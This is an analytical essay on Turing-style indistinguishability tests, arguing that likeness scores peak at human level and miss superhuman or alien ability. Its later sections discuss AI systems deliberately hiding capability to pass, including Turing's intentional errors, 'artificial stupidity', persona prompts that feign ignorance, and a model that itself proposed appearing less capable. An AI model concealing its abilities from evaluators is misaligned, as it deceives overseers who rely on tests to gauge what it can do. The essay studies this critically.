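# Human-Level Ceilings in Indistinguishability Tests, and What They Miss in Superhuman and Alien Intelligence

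## What an indistinguishability test measures

An indistinguishability test scores a machine by how hard it is to tell from a human. The best known is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and which uses typed conversation. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, lists nine variants. They include BotPrize, a competition to build a video-game player that human judges could not tell from a person, and the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to screen out bots, in which the judge is a program. In all three tests, a machine does better the more it behaves as a human would. Any score with that property is a likeness score, whether a person awards it or a formula computes it.

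### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y, questions both, and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

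Turing's text is inconsistent about whether the machine should pass for a woman or simply for a human being, and the standard version of the test drops gender. In that version, a machine and a human witness each try to convince a judge that they are the human. The judge may raise almost any subject. Turing's examples are a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, an addition problem and a chess endgame. He assumed, without working out the theory of the game, that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give.

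The teleprinter also hides differences that Turing considered irrelevant. He did not want to penalise a machine for its appearance, or a man for being slower than an aeroplane. But the teleprinter does not hide unhuman habits of mind, which still appear in the typed answers.

Researchers now run the game in two forms. In the three-party form, the judge questions a machine and a human witness at once and picks one as the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app, with a five-minute limit in their main studies. In the two-party form, the judge questions one hidden witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing described something close to this in a 1952 radio broadcast, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. According to the Open Encyclopedia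 of Cognitive Science, he also recognized that jurors afraid of being fooled might answer "machine" every time. Jones and Bergen point out that a judge can also err by calling everyone human. Either habit changes the two-party score even if the machine stays the same. In the three-party form, the judge knows that exactly one witness is human and can compare the two directly.

The usual result of a three-party test is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. If a machine's win rate is 30%, the judges are right 70% of the time. Judges who cannot tell the two apart can only guess, which gives a win rate of 50%. Jones and Bergen therefore count 50% as a pass, and several language models reached it in their experiments when prompted to play a suitable character. Careless judges clicking at random would also produce 50%, so the experimenters put ELIZA,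 a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, through the same procedure. The judges identified it as the machine often enough to show that they were not merely guessing.

A win rate above 50% means that judges chose the machine as the human more often than they chose the actual human. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass, and a stronger one than a rate of 50%. Taken literally, though, it is a failure of indistinguishability, because the judges are still separating the two witnesses but mislabeling them. Jones and Bergen attribute the result to judges comparing each witness with a mental picture of what people are like, which a real person can fit less well than a good imitator does.

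Turing set no pass mark. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, and some later accounts have treated this prediction as the pass mark. By that standard, a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges, and in 2014 some people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed because it fooled 33%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the prediction from the test, and treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable.

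### What Turing claimed for a pass

Turing did not define thinking by his game. In the 1952 broadcast he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". The Open Encyclopedia describes doing well in the game as, in his view, sufficient for thinking but not necessary. In the same way, being a whale is sufficient for being a mammal but not necessary, because mice are mammals too. On this reading, a machine that does badly in the game may still think.

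Turing recognized that the imitation game may be unfair to machines that think differently from people. He observed that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic. Similarly, machines might do "something which ought to be described as thinking" that is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that if someone can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

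Turing's reply is a good answer to the question he was asking, which was whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well in the game. One clear success settles that question, however many thinking machines fail. But the reply doesn't help someone who has a particular machine that fails and wants to know what it can do.

Turing claimed that something able to converse with people probably has intelligence like theirs, not that nothing else could have it. Critics have called the test chauvinistic because it recognises intelligence only in things that can hold a conversation with humans, a charge the Stanford Encyclopedia calls "completely beside the point". The entry gives examples of intelligent things that would fail, such as creatures who do not share the human way of life, or a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie when asked "Are you a machine?" Kabbach (2025),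 in *Normality and the Turing Test*, compares the mistake of reading the test as a necessary condition for intelligence to supposing that only English speakers possess the faculty of language.

But the defence works by making no claim about failures, and people do draw conclusions from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who wrote in 2020 that not passing disqualifies an AI from being intelligent. The entry remarks that their account of the test must differ a good deal from its own. Anyone who uses a win rate to gauge ability treats low scores as meaningful as well as high ones, and so takes 20% to be worse than 40%.

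More of the debate has been about whether passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature, usually called Blockhead, that finds every response in a gigantic tree of prepared answers. It would behave like a person for a lifetime, yet Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, no behavioural test can logically guarantee intelligence. The usual reply is that nobody could build Blockhead. Drew McDermott calculated that the table for a conversation of just fifty exchanges would have about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this does not rule out every other way of faking intelligence. A more practical doubt is that people are too easily persuaded that a program is intelligent. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports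 that scholars who met in London in October 2025 to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper agreed that the test should be retired for this reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia favours a milder reading, on which success is evidence of intelligence and more success is stronger evidence, especially over long sessions with skilled judges. If a pass raises the probability that a machine is intelligent, a failure must lower it at least a little, by an amount that depends on how many intelligent machines would fail. Suppose that one thinking machine in ten would pass and that no unthinking machine ever would. Someone who starts at 50% would become certain after a pass but would drop only to about 47% after a failure. A failure therefore shows nothing on the logical reading, and almost nothing on the probabilistic one if thinking machines often behave in unhuman ways. If almost all of them behaved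 like people, a failure would be strong evidence against intelligence, and the complaint that the test is unfair to strange minds would matter much less.

### Human level and superhuman

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test is best understood as a test of humanlikeness, and Hernández-Orallo repeats an older verdict that it measures "humanity", not intelligence. This leaves open which humans set the standard. Kabbach argues that Turing's target was the average mind, not the exceptional one, and that a machine must therefore make ordinary people's mistakes to pass. In an experiment, the human witnesses set the standard. Jones and Bergen used psychology undergraduates in San Diego and workers from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants.

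Outside the Turing test, too, the phrase "human level" covers several quite different references:

- the average person, without special training in the task;
- the expert, who does the task for a living or has studied it for years;
- the best individual, such as the reigning champion of a game;
- the organised group, such as a company or a research laboratory, which can do things that no member could do alone.

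Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on whether it is compared with average or best human performance. Hernández-Orallo describes a game-playing system that reached the maximum score in Pac-Man, 999,990 points, and puts human play at around 15,693 points on average and 266,330 at best. The system scored about 64 times the human average and not quite four times the human best. He warns that such ratios mean little because game points are an arbitrary scale, but the two human figures still differ by a factor of 17. A system scoring 100,000 would be far above the human average and well below the human best. Charts of AI progress usually hide this difference because they draw human performance as a single horizontal line, taken from one expert or from a sample of people.

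"Superhuman" has the same ambiguity. It means better than a stated human reference on a stated task, and the improvement can be in quality, speed or scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and is strongest on tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

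A system can be superhuman in speed or scale without being superhuman in quality. A translation program no better than a competent human translator is still superhuman in speed if it finishes a novel in a minute, and in scale if it can work on ten thousand novels at once.

Bostrom also uses different points of comparison for different forms of superintelligence. For speed, he uses the typical human mind. For the collective form, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the system must vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many general domains. Those systems would naturally include firms and scientific communities. An older definition of his, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in the Alignment Forum's entry on superintelligence, uses the best individual humans and describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically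 every field". A machine could meet one of these standards and still fall far short of the others.

A system's capability is what it can do, and its displayed behaviour is what it does in a given test. A grandmother who once played chess for her county might narrowly lose to her six-year-old grandson on purpose, so that he enjoys the game. The result shows how she played that afternoon, but it is a poor guide to how well she can play. Such results are more likely to underestimate a player's skill than to overestimate it, because she can lose to a strong player whenever she likes but couldn't regularly beat one without the skill to do it. Displayed skill is therefore good evidence of capability, while its absence may reflect only what the occasion called for. An imitation game calls for behaving like a human, so a system may not display everything it can do.

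Two complaints against indistinguishability tests follow from this. The first is that they cannot measure superhuman skill. Once a machine's behaviour matches the human witness's, further ability cannot raise its score for likeness, and openly using that ability may lower it. The second is that they penalise alien competence, meaning real ability whose methods, errors, concepts or profile of strengths differ markedly from those of people, because the judge's only task is to spot such differences.

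## Why a likeness score is highest at human level

A likeness score cannot measure skill beyond the human level. We can see why by counting how often a judge can be right, which is easiest in a two-party test with equal odds. A coin toss decides whether the judge talks to a human or to the machine, and at the end the judge says which it was.

### The best possible judge

Every conversation that could take place in the test has one probability of occurring with a human witness and another of occurring with the machine. If a conversation has a probability of 3% with a human and 1% with the machine, a judge who sees it and answers "human" will be right three times out of four. The best possible judge knows both probabilities for every conversation and always names the more likely source. Real judges don't know these probabilities, and they can't do better than the best possible judge from the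 same conversations.

How often this judge is right depends on the total variation distance between human and machine behaviour, which measures how little the two sets of numbers overlap. To calculate it, take the smaller of the two numbers next to each conversation, add up all these smaller numbers, and subtract the total from 1. The distance is 0 if the human and the machine would produce every conversation equally often, and 1 if no conversation could come from both. Writing TV for the distance:

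probability that the best judge is right = 1/2 + TV/2

The coin toss halves every number on the list. The best judge goes with the larger number next to each conversation, so each conversation adds half its smaller number to the judge's chance of error. The smaller numbers add up to 1 − TV, so the judge is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2 and right with probability (1 + TV)/2. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) gives a version of this proof and calls the result standard. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the result to software said to detect AI-written essays. Better software can approach this limit on accuracy but can't pass it, because the limit comes from the overlap between human and AI text.

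When TV is 0, the best judge is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. TV is 0 only when the two distributions match exactly. If they differ anywhere, some conversations are more likely with a human and others with the machine, and the best judge uses both kinds to tell them apart. TV depends on how much the distributions differ, not why, so a machine becomes easier to identify whether it writes proofs no human could write or can't finish a sentence.

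### An example with hard sums

Suppose the judge asks hard sums and looks only at whether the answers are right. The judge knows that a human gets each sum right 60% of the time.

Consider a human who is right 60% of the time. Against a machine that is always right, the best judge answers "machine" after a right answer and "human" after a wrong one. This identifies every machine and 40% of the humans, so the judge is right 70% of the time on average. Against a machine that is right only 20% of the time, the best judge does the opposite and identifies 60% of the humans and 80% of the machines, which is again 70% on average. Both machines differ from the human by 40 percentage points in accuracy, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4 in both cases.

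After five questions, the two machines are no longer equally easy to catch. A human gets all five sums right only about 8% of the time, so a judge who answers "machine" after five right answers, and "human" otherwise, is right about 96% of the time. Against the weaker machine, the best judge answers "machine" after at most one right answer, and is right about 83% of the time. The always-right machine is easier to catch because a single wrong answer proves the witness is human. No score proves whether the witness is a human or the weaker machine, because either could get it.

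| Machine's rate of right answers | Best judge is right after one question | Best judge is right after five questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 83% |
| 40% | 60% | 68% |
| 60% (the human rate) | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 70% | 96% |

Very different machines can therefore get the same score. After five questions, the best judge succeeds about 83% of the time whether the machine answers 94% of questions correctly or only 20%. Someone who knew only the judge's success rate couldn't tell whether the machine was excellent or terrible at arithmetic.

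The middle row also describes a machine that could answer every sum but errs on purpose at the human rate. The judge is right 50% of the time against it. This works only because the judge in the example sees just whether each answer is right or wrong. Suppose the judge also sees the answers, and that people usually go wrong by forgetting to carry a digit, while the machine picks its wrong answers at random. TV is then above 0 even though people and the machine are both right 60% of the time, and the judge can catch the machine by its unusual errors. Kabbach makes the same point about spelling: a machine that wants to pass needs to make the spelling mistakes that ordinary people make, and finding out what those are is a research project in itself.

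### Win rates above 50%

In the three-party test, a judge who decides by coin toss is right 50% of the time, whoever the witnesses are. The best judge does at least as well, so a machine can win at most 50% of its games against that judge, and it reaches 50% only when its behaviour matches the human's exactly. In a three-party version of the arithmetic example, with five questions to each witness, the always-right machine would win about 4% of its games, and the machine that is right 20% of the time would win about 9%.

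Experiments have nevertheless produced higher rates, such as the 73% that Jones and Bergen recorded for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The judges in those games told the two witnesses apart but mislabeled them, and would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict.

This can happen with the sums if a judge believes that people get them right and computers garble them. The judge picks whichever witness gave the right answer, and tosses a coin if both did. After one question, the always-right machine wins 70% of its games. Against a judge who knew that people often fail at these sums, the same machine would win 30%. The 40-point difference comes entirely from the first judge's mistaken idea of people.

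A higher rate of this kind doesn't reliably mean more right answers. On a sum that most people get wrong, a judge who looks for the typical human answer will prefer the common wrong answer. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) describes this effect in a Turing-style score that uses a formula in place of a judge. The formula compares one randomly chosen answer from a model with one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is more common among humans. A model that always gives the most common human answer never loses, and it wins whenever the person gives a less common one, so it can score as more human than people do.

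Saxena and colleagues applied this score to a survey that asks American households how they would respond to an unexpected change in earnings and offers seven possible answers. They compared ordinary language models with decision models, a newer kind of system that assigns a probability to each option. Most of the language models concentrated their answers on so few options that they fitted the human answers worse than a model giving all seven options equal weight. The best decision models matched the spread of human answers much more closely. But 23 of the 36 win-rate comparisons between the two groups showed no significant difference, and the rest split almost evenly. A model can therefore have a good win rate even if it matches humans poorly as a group.

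In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen treat a rate above 50% as a stronger kind of pass. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) replies that a machine should never outperform humans in such a test, and that a rate above 50% is a sign that something went wrong with the experiment. That is true for the best judge, but a well-run experiment can also produce such a rate, because ordinary judges have mistaken ideas about people. A machine with a 73% win rate is better than the human witnesses at convincing those particular judges that it is human. The rate doesn't measure whether the machine is better than people at arithmetic, chemistry or anything else the judges might have asked about, and the advantage would vanish if the judges learned what real people are like.

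### Weak judges and short talks

The score peaks sharply at the human level for the best judge, but the peak is flatter for real judges. A judge who cannot do hard sums and has no calculator can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. To this judge, a machine that is right 20% of the time, a machine that is always right and an ordinary person may all look the same. The judge will then be right about 50% of the time against either machine, so the peak becomes a plateau where large differences in skill don't affect the score.

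*A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (2023) defines a machine as undetectable only relative to a context, which includes the human distribution, the features of the text that judges look at, and the set of judges allowed. The same machine can therefore be undetectable in one context and obvious in another. Hernández-Orallo says that when an imitator fools a judge, the imitator may be good, the judge may be bad, or both may be true.

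A likeness score depends on the judge. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports that human judges found it harder to tell where a response came from as OpenAI's models advanced from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and their responses became more humanlike. But when the models were the judges, GPT-5 detected the distinguishing information more accurately than GPT-4. A human judge's failure to tell a model's responses from a person's is therefore weak evidence that the responses don't differ.

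Short conversations have a similar effect even on the best judge. If a machine answers 65% of questions correctly and humans answer 60% correctly, the best judge is right 52.5% of the time after one question, about 55% after five, and about 70% after a hundred. An experimenter with a hundred games would not notice the difference in the one- and five-question versions, because chance typically moves a result from a hundred games by about 5 points. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Under that rule, every machine close enough to the human level passes, whether slightly worse than people or slightly better.

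Longer tests narrow the plateau again, as long as some difference exists. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves bounds on the total variation distance when a judge receives several independent texts from the same source. The chance of confusing human and machine texts shrinks exponentially as the number of texts grows, and faster when the original difference is larger. Answers in a conversation are not independent, so the result doesn't carry over exactly, but more material still can't leave a judge worse off, because the judge can always ignore it.

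Most experiments don't give judges that much time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) objects that the usual five-minute limit is not in Turing's rules, and that time pressure may push human players towards simpler strategies. A chatbot can also exploit any fixed limit by giving long answers, which leaves the judge less time for questions. The paper also criticises an experiment that replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and lengthened the games at the same time. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results came from the new model and how much from the extra time.

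The choice of questions matters as well as their number. Schnell points out that Turing's judge can choose each question based on the answers so far, while an essay detector can only assess the text it is given. A judge who adapts can always do at least as well as one with a fixed list of questions. But a judge who spends five minutes asking about the witness's weekend will learn nothing about its arithmetic, so superhuman skill at arithmetic won't affect the machine's score.

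### Choosing stronger humans

One possible fix is to compare the machine with more skilled people. Schnell notes that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a mathematician proving a lemma writes very differently from a schoolchild in an exam. An experimenter therefore has to choose which humans to use, and could choose experts.

Suppose the human witness is now an expert who gets 95% of the hard sums right. The peak moves from 60% to 95%. After five questions, the best judge's accuracy against the always-right machine falls from 96% to about 61%, while the judge's accuracy against the machine that perfectly imitated the ordinary person rises from 50% to about 85%. If the human witness has a calculator and never makes a mistake, the peak moves to 100%, and the judge can no longer use the sums to tell the always-right machine from the human.

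At that point a machine can't lose marks for being more accurate than the human reference, because nobody can be more than 100% right. But it could still give itself away by answering faster than a person can type into a calculator, and even a strong human reference often fails at harder tasks. Suppose a research team, with all its tools, can solve 30% of a set of open problems. After one problem, the best possible judge correctly identifies the machine 65% of the time, whether the machine can solve 60% of the problems or none of them. Even with the team instead of the average person as the point of comparison, a machine that does twice as well still loses marks for it.

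In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues generalize the test by drawing both the reference and the judge at random from chosen populations. These populations need not be human, so a canine version could use dogs as the reference and other dogs as judges. They note that an imitator may have to look stupid to match a weak reference, for example by slowing down when it multiplies five-digit numbers. They call a human reference "useless below and beyond" the human level.

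The proposed remedy is to replace the human reference step by step. A population of programs compete with each other, the more successful ones get more weight in the next population, and the process repeats, so later contestants face stronger opponents. But the game is matching pennies, in which one player wins by predicting the other's choice of heads or tails and the other wins by avoiding prediction, so a program gains nothing from a general resemblance to its opponent. If each round were instead a contest in resemblance, the reference would get stronger, but a program well ahead of the current reference would still score badly in that round.

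Kabbach argues that the Turing test targets average intelligence, based partly on a remark Turing reportedly made at Bell Laboratories in 1943. Turing said that he was not after a powerful brain, only "a mediocre brain, something like the President of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company". In Kabbach's view, a steadily improving system is at first too bad to seem normal, then good enough for a while, and then too good. He calls the attempt to build exceptional performers "artificial smartness" and thinks that language models such as ChatGPT are part of it, so he considers them unlikely to pass consistently.

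There is some evidence that judges can take very good performance as a sign of a machine. Kabbach reports that judges at the first Loebner Prize competition, a Turing test contest held in Boston in 1991, repeatedly mistook a human participant for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. In practical tests at the University of Reading in 2008 and at Bletchley Park in 2012, judges often identified machines by their perfect spelling.

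The argument is weaker as a forecast, though. Kabbach concedes that a conversation may never reach a subject on which normal and correct answers differ, and that developers could train a model to make normal mistakes. Jones and Bergen got models to play a suitable character with only a prompt. A more capable model can stay in the "good enough" zone, because the zones describe its behaviour in the test, not its ability. Kabbach's argument does hold for a system that answers every question as well as it can.

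### Peaked, capped and open scores

The ceiling in a likeness score differs from other ceilings. Three kinds of score behave differently once a machine is better than people:

- A peaked score is highest at human likeness and falls on both sides of it. A win rate with the best judge is a peaked score, and so is any formula that measures the distance between a machine's answers and human answers.
- A capped score rises with skill up to a maximum and then stays flat. A school exam marked out of 100 is capped, as are many AI benchmarks and definitions of general intelligence that stop at the human level.
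- An open scale has no built-in maximum at the human level. The Pac-Man score is open in this sense, because the game's maximum is far above the best human score.

The arithmetic example can be scored in all three ways. The machines are right 20%, 60% and 100% of the time, and a human is right 60% of the time. Plain accuracy, which isn't capped at human level, gives them 20, 60 and 100. A capped score, the percentage of human performance reached up to a maximum of 100, gives them 33, 100 and 100, so the two better machines tie. A likeness score, the percentage of the time the best judge is wrong after five questions, gives them 17, 50 and 4. It ranks the most accurate machine last, below the one that is right 20% of the time.

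Weak judges can make a peaked score behave like a capped one over part of its range. If the judge can't tell good answers from very good ones, the score rises until the machine is competent and then levels off. A high score could then mean human-level skill or skill far beyond it. If the judges improve, the same machine's score may fall even though its ability has not fallen.

Whether a peak at human level is a fault depends on what the score is for. Hernández-Orallo groups the Turing test with tasks where performance cannot go beyond human level, such as generating a realistic human voice. A voice generator that sounds exactly like a person has done what its makers wanted. But he calls it absurd to make a self-driving car drive like an average human, since accident rates and pollution are better targets.

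Turing never offered the imitation game as a scale, and his argument needed only one clear success. The philosopher Aaron Sloman, whom Hernández-Orallo quotes, says that Turing "did not propose his 'imitation game' as a test for intelligence", even though he occasionally called it a test. *Beyond pass or fail* likewise describes the game as a thought experiment that later researchers turned into a benchmark. The criticism of likeness scores therefore applies to the researchers who later used win rates to rank machines, and Turing's more limited purpose gives them no reason to rely on win rates above the human level.

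When machines were worse than people at everything a judge might ask about, becoming more skilled usually also made them more humanlike, so a rising win rate was a fair sign of progress. Once a machine is better than people at some things and worse at others, becoming more skilled can make it less humanlike. Its win rate should rise if it improves at small talk, where it was behind, but fall if it improves at difficult arithmetic, where it was already ahead, and lets the judge see the improvement. If it improves at both, the win rate could go either way.

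## Passing by hiding superhuman skill

A machine that is better than people at something can keep a high win rate by hiding that skill. Turing described this tactic in 1950, and the language models that do well in today's tests follow prompts that encourage it.

### Turing's wrong sum

Turing considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose one by setting it sums and noticing its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine built for the game would deliberately make mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) discusses this passage and mentions an easier option, which is for the machine to say that it can't work out the answer.

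Turing's paper also contains an example of such a mistake, whether or not he intended it. In the sample dialogue that introduces the game, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't point out the error or say whether the witness is a person or a machine. The answer is 100 too low, a mistake a person could easily make by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds.

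The rest of the dialogue is also consistent with a machine hiding its abilities. When asked for a sonnet, the witness declines and says "I never could write poetry". When asked for a chess move, the witness takes 15 seconds to find a checkmate that is one move away. A person of modest talents could have given all of these answers, and so could a machine that can't write sonnets or one that writes good sonnets and adds instantly. The dialogue shows that the witness has enough skill to find the checkmate and come within 100 of the sum, but it sets no upper limit on the witness's ability.

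### Artificial stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy call an AI "artificially stupid" at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match a human's ability. Early entrants to the Loebner Prize did this. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) describes a winning program that sometimes mistyped a word, backspaced over it and typed it again at human speed, purely to fool the judge.

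The example comes up in their summary of *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), in which the computer scientists Hayes and Ford argued that passing the test is "not a sensible goal" for AI and that loyalty to Turing's vision had begun to damage the field. According to Sugawara and Tsugita, Hayes and Ford also complained that the test forces machines to hide their inhuman abilities, and pointed out that people can fail it. Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) had already concluded that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

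These complaints reflect a worry that a programmer who wants to win such a contest has little reason to improve a program's reasoning if typing errors and changes of subject work better. Trazzi and Yampolskiy give the example of A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot that won the Loebner Prize in 2000, 2001 and 2004. It relied on a very long list of canned answers and had no store of knowledge or way of drawing inferences.

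But A.L.I.C.E. and Eugene Goostman were hiding weakness. Goostman's designers presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English so that judges would forgive its bad grammar and ignorance. That ignorance was real, whereas Turing's imagined machine would only pretend to be ignorant. The two cases call for opposite conclusions about ability, but a judge who accepts the excuse cannot tell them apart, and neither can anyone who sees only the win rate.

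Deliberate limits are often harmless elsewhere. Video-game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot because perfect aim would make them no fun to play against. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that made an appointment by telephone and said "uh" as a person might. Nobody was using the enemy's aim or the "uh" to estimate what the software could do, so neither led to a wrong estimate.

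Trazzi and Yampolskiy also want to use artificial stupidity for safety. They suggest holding a general AI system to roughly human limits, for example by restricting its processing speed and memory. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the system could then keep a permanent copy of Wikipedia. They accept that a machine with restricted hardware might still think far better than people do. A system that lacks the memory for a task can't do it, whereas a system that gets sums wrong on request can also get them right on request. An indistinguishability test would give the two systems the same score if they produced the same answers.

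### Jones and Bergen's personas

Jones and Bergen released their experiment as a preprint in March 2025 and published it, with an extra study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. For the original work, they recruited 126 undergraduates and then repeated the procedure with 158 Prolific workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and a typical game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

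The machine witnesses were ELIZA and three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. They also gave it the instructions that human players received, a description of the interface and some recent news. In the persona condition, which used only GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, they used a longer prompt that told the model to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and that it did not have expansive world knowledge. They had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the prompt and models that worked best.

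All the machines replied after a short delay based on the lengths of the message they had received and their answer. An instant reply would have given them away, much as instant addition would have given away Turing's machine.

The table shows the win rates.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
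| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4o can write programs and explain organic chemistry, yet its win rate was about the same as ELIZA's. GPT-4.5 without the persona had a higher win rate than ELIZA, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either group of participants. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, including one who thought an AI would not be so rude.

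### What the persona changed

The experiment can't show that hiding superhuman knowledge caused the jump from 36% to 73%, because the persona changed several things at once. It made the model sound young, shy, slangy and less well informed, and any of these changes could have convinced the judges.

The claimed ignorance probably helped less than the style. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while they made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. If pleading ignorance helped only when the judge was testing knowledge, and turned every one of those games from a loss into a win, it would have added 12 points to the win rate. GPT-4.5 gained 37. This bound is rough, because the 12% is an average over all the witnesses and a model can also reveal how much it knows in small talk. Still, it fits the reasons judges gave, which cited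 linguistic style in 27% of verdicts, more than any other kind of reason.

The correct verdicts are better evidence that knowledge can give a machine away. Judges who said a witness seemed human because of a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One explained, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." These judges may simply have been better in general, and Jones and Bergen raise the same possibility about the questions judges asked. But their accuracy is what one would expect if openly knowing more than people do makes a machine seem less human.

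An experiment could separate the effects of slang and feigned ignorance by varying them independently. Some witnesses would use slang but answer every question as well as they could, some would plead ignorance in a model's usual style, and others would do both or neither. The judges would also have to ask hard questions in every game, because easy ones would reveal little superhuman skill even if a witness answered them fully.

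The results do support a weaker conclusion, that the win rate tracked what GPT-4.5 displayed rather than its general ability. The model had the same knowledge of chemistry under both prompts, because a page of instructions about slang doesn't affect that knowledge, yet its win rate doubled. A measure that rewards a system for concealing what it can do is an unsafe way to estimate its ability.

Jones and Bergen do not think that the persona undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that superficial tricks alone can't make a model succeed, though they can make it fail, because it has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. That is a fair defence of the claim that the models imitate people well. It also makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a system that passes for a person could be useful for fraud. But it does not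 address the question here, which is what the imitation tells us about everything else the model can do.

The models without a persona were also told to seem human, so their low scores were not simply the result of openly behaving like machines. Jones and Bergen conclude that even very capable models could not easily work out for themselves what would look human. On that reading, the 36% score reflects a real lack of one skill, knowing how to pass for an ordinary person. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

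### Later tests with human judges

The published version added a study that tripled the time limit to 15 minutes. The study used 205 Prolific workers and 396 games, and judges could not finish early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again by their criterion.

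Only LLaMa allows a clean comparison of short and long games, because the model, the persona and the source of participants all stayed the same. Its win rate with Prolific workers fell from 65% in short games to 56% in long ones. A drop of that size between samples of about 150 games could easily be chance, but a drop is what one would expect if judges use extra time to find differences. In the long games, judges still did not pick out the human more often than chance. A median of 22 messages per conversation was not enough for ordinary people to get past the persona, so any knowledge it hid still had no visible effect on the score.

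Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish and expected the machine to fail. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. Thirty-six people completed the experiment in May 2026, each playing judge and witness at the same time, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided.

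The researchers described the experiment to the model, ChatGPT 5.2, and asked it to suggest a persona prompt. The prompt begins by describing an ordinary Finnish student or worker and goes on, in translation, "Your aim is not to appear intelligent or helpful". It allows the model to forget details and contradict itself now and then, and tells it to avoid understanding everything "too quickly and perfectly". The researchers had not asked for concealment, but the model suggested looking less capable as a way to do well in the test, which is the strategy Turing had expected of a well-designed machine. This was one prompt from one model, and the researchers did not compare it with a prompt that left out the concealment.

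Like the American judges, the Finnish judges made most of their mistakes by relying on style. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. The machine answered in colloquial Finnish that they shouldn't worry so much about what other people think. The human recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge took the machine for the human because it had left out a comma and used a spoken form of a verb. Judges gave colloquial language as a reason 23 times, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In earlier imitation games, where people from one social group pretended to belong to another, judging by language had been the most accurate way to spot the impostor.

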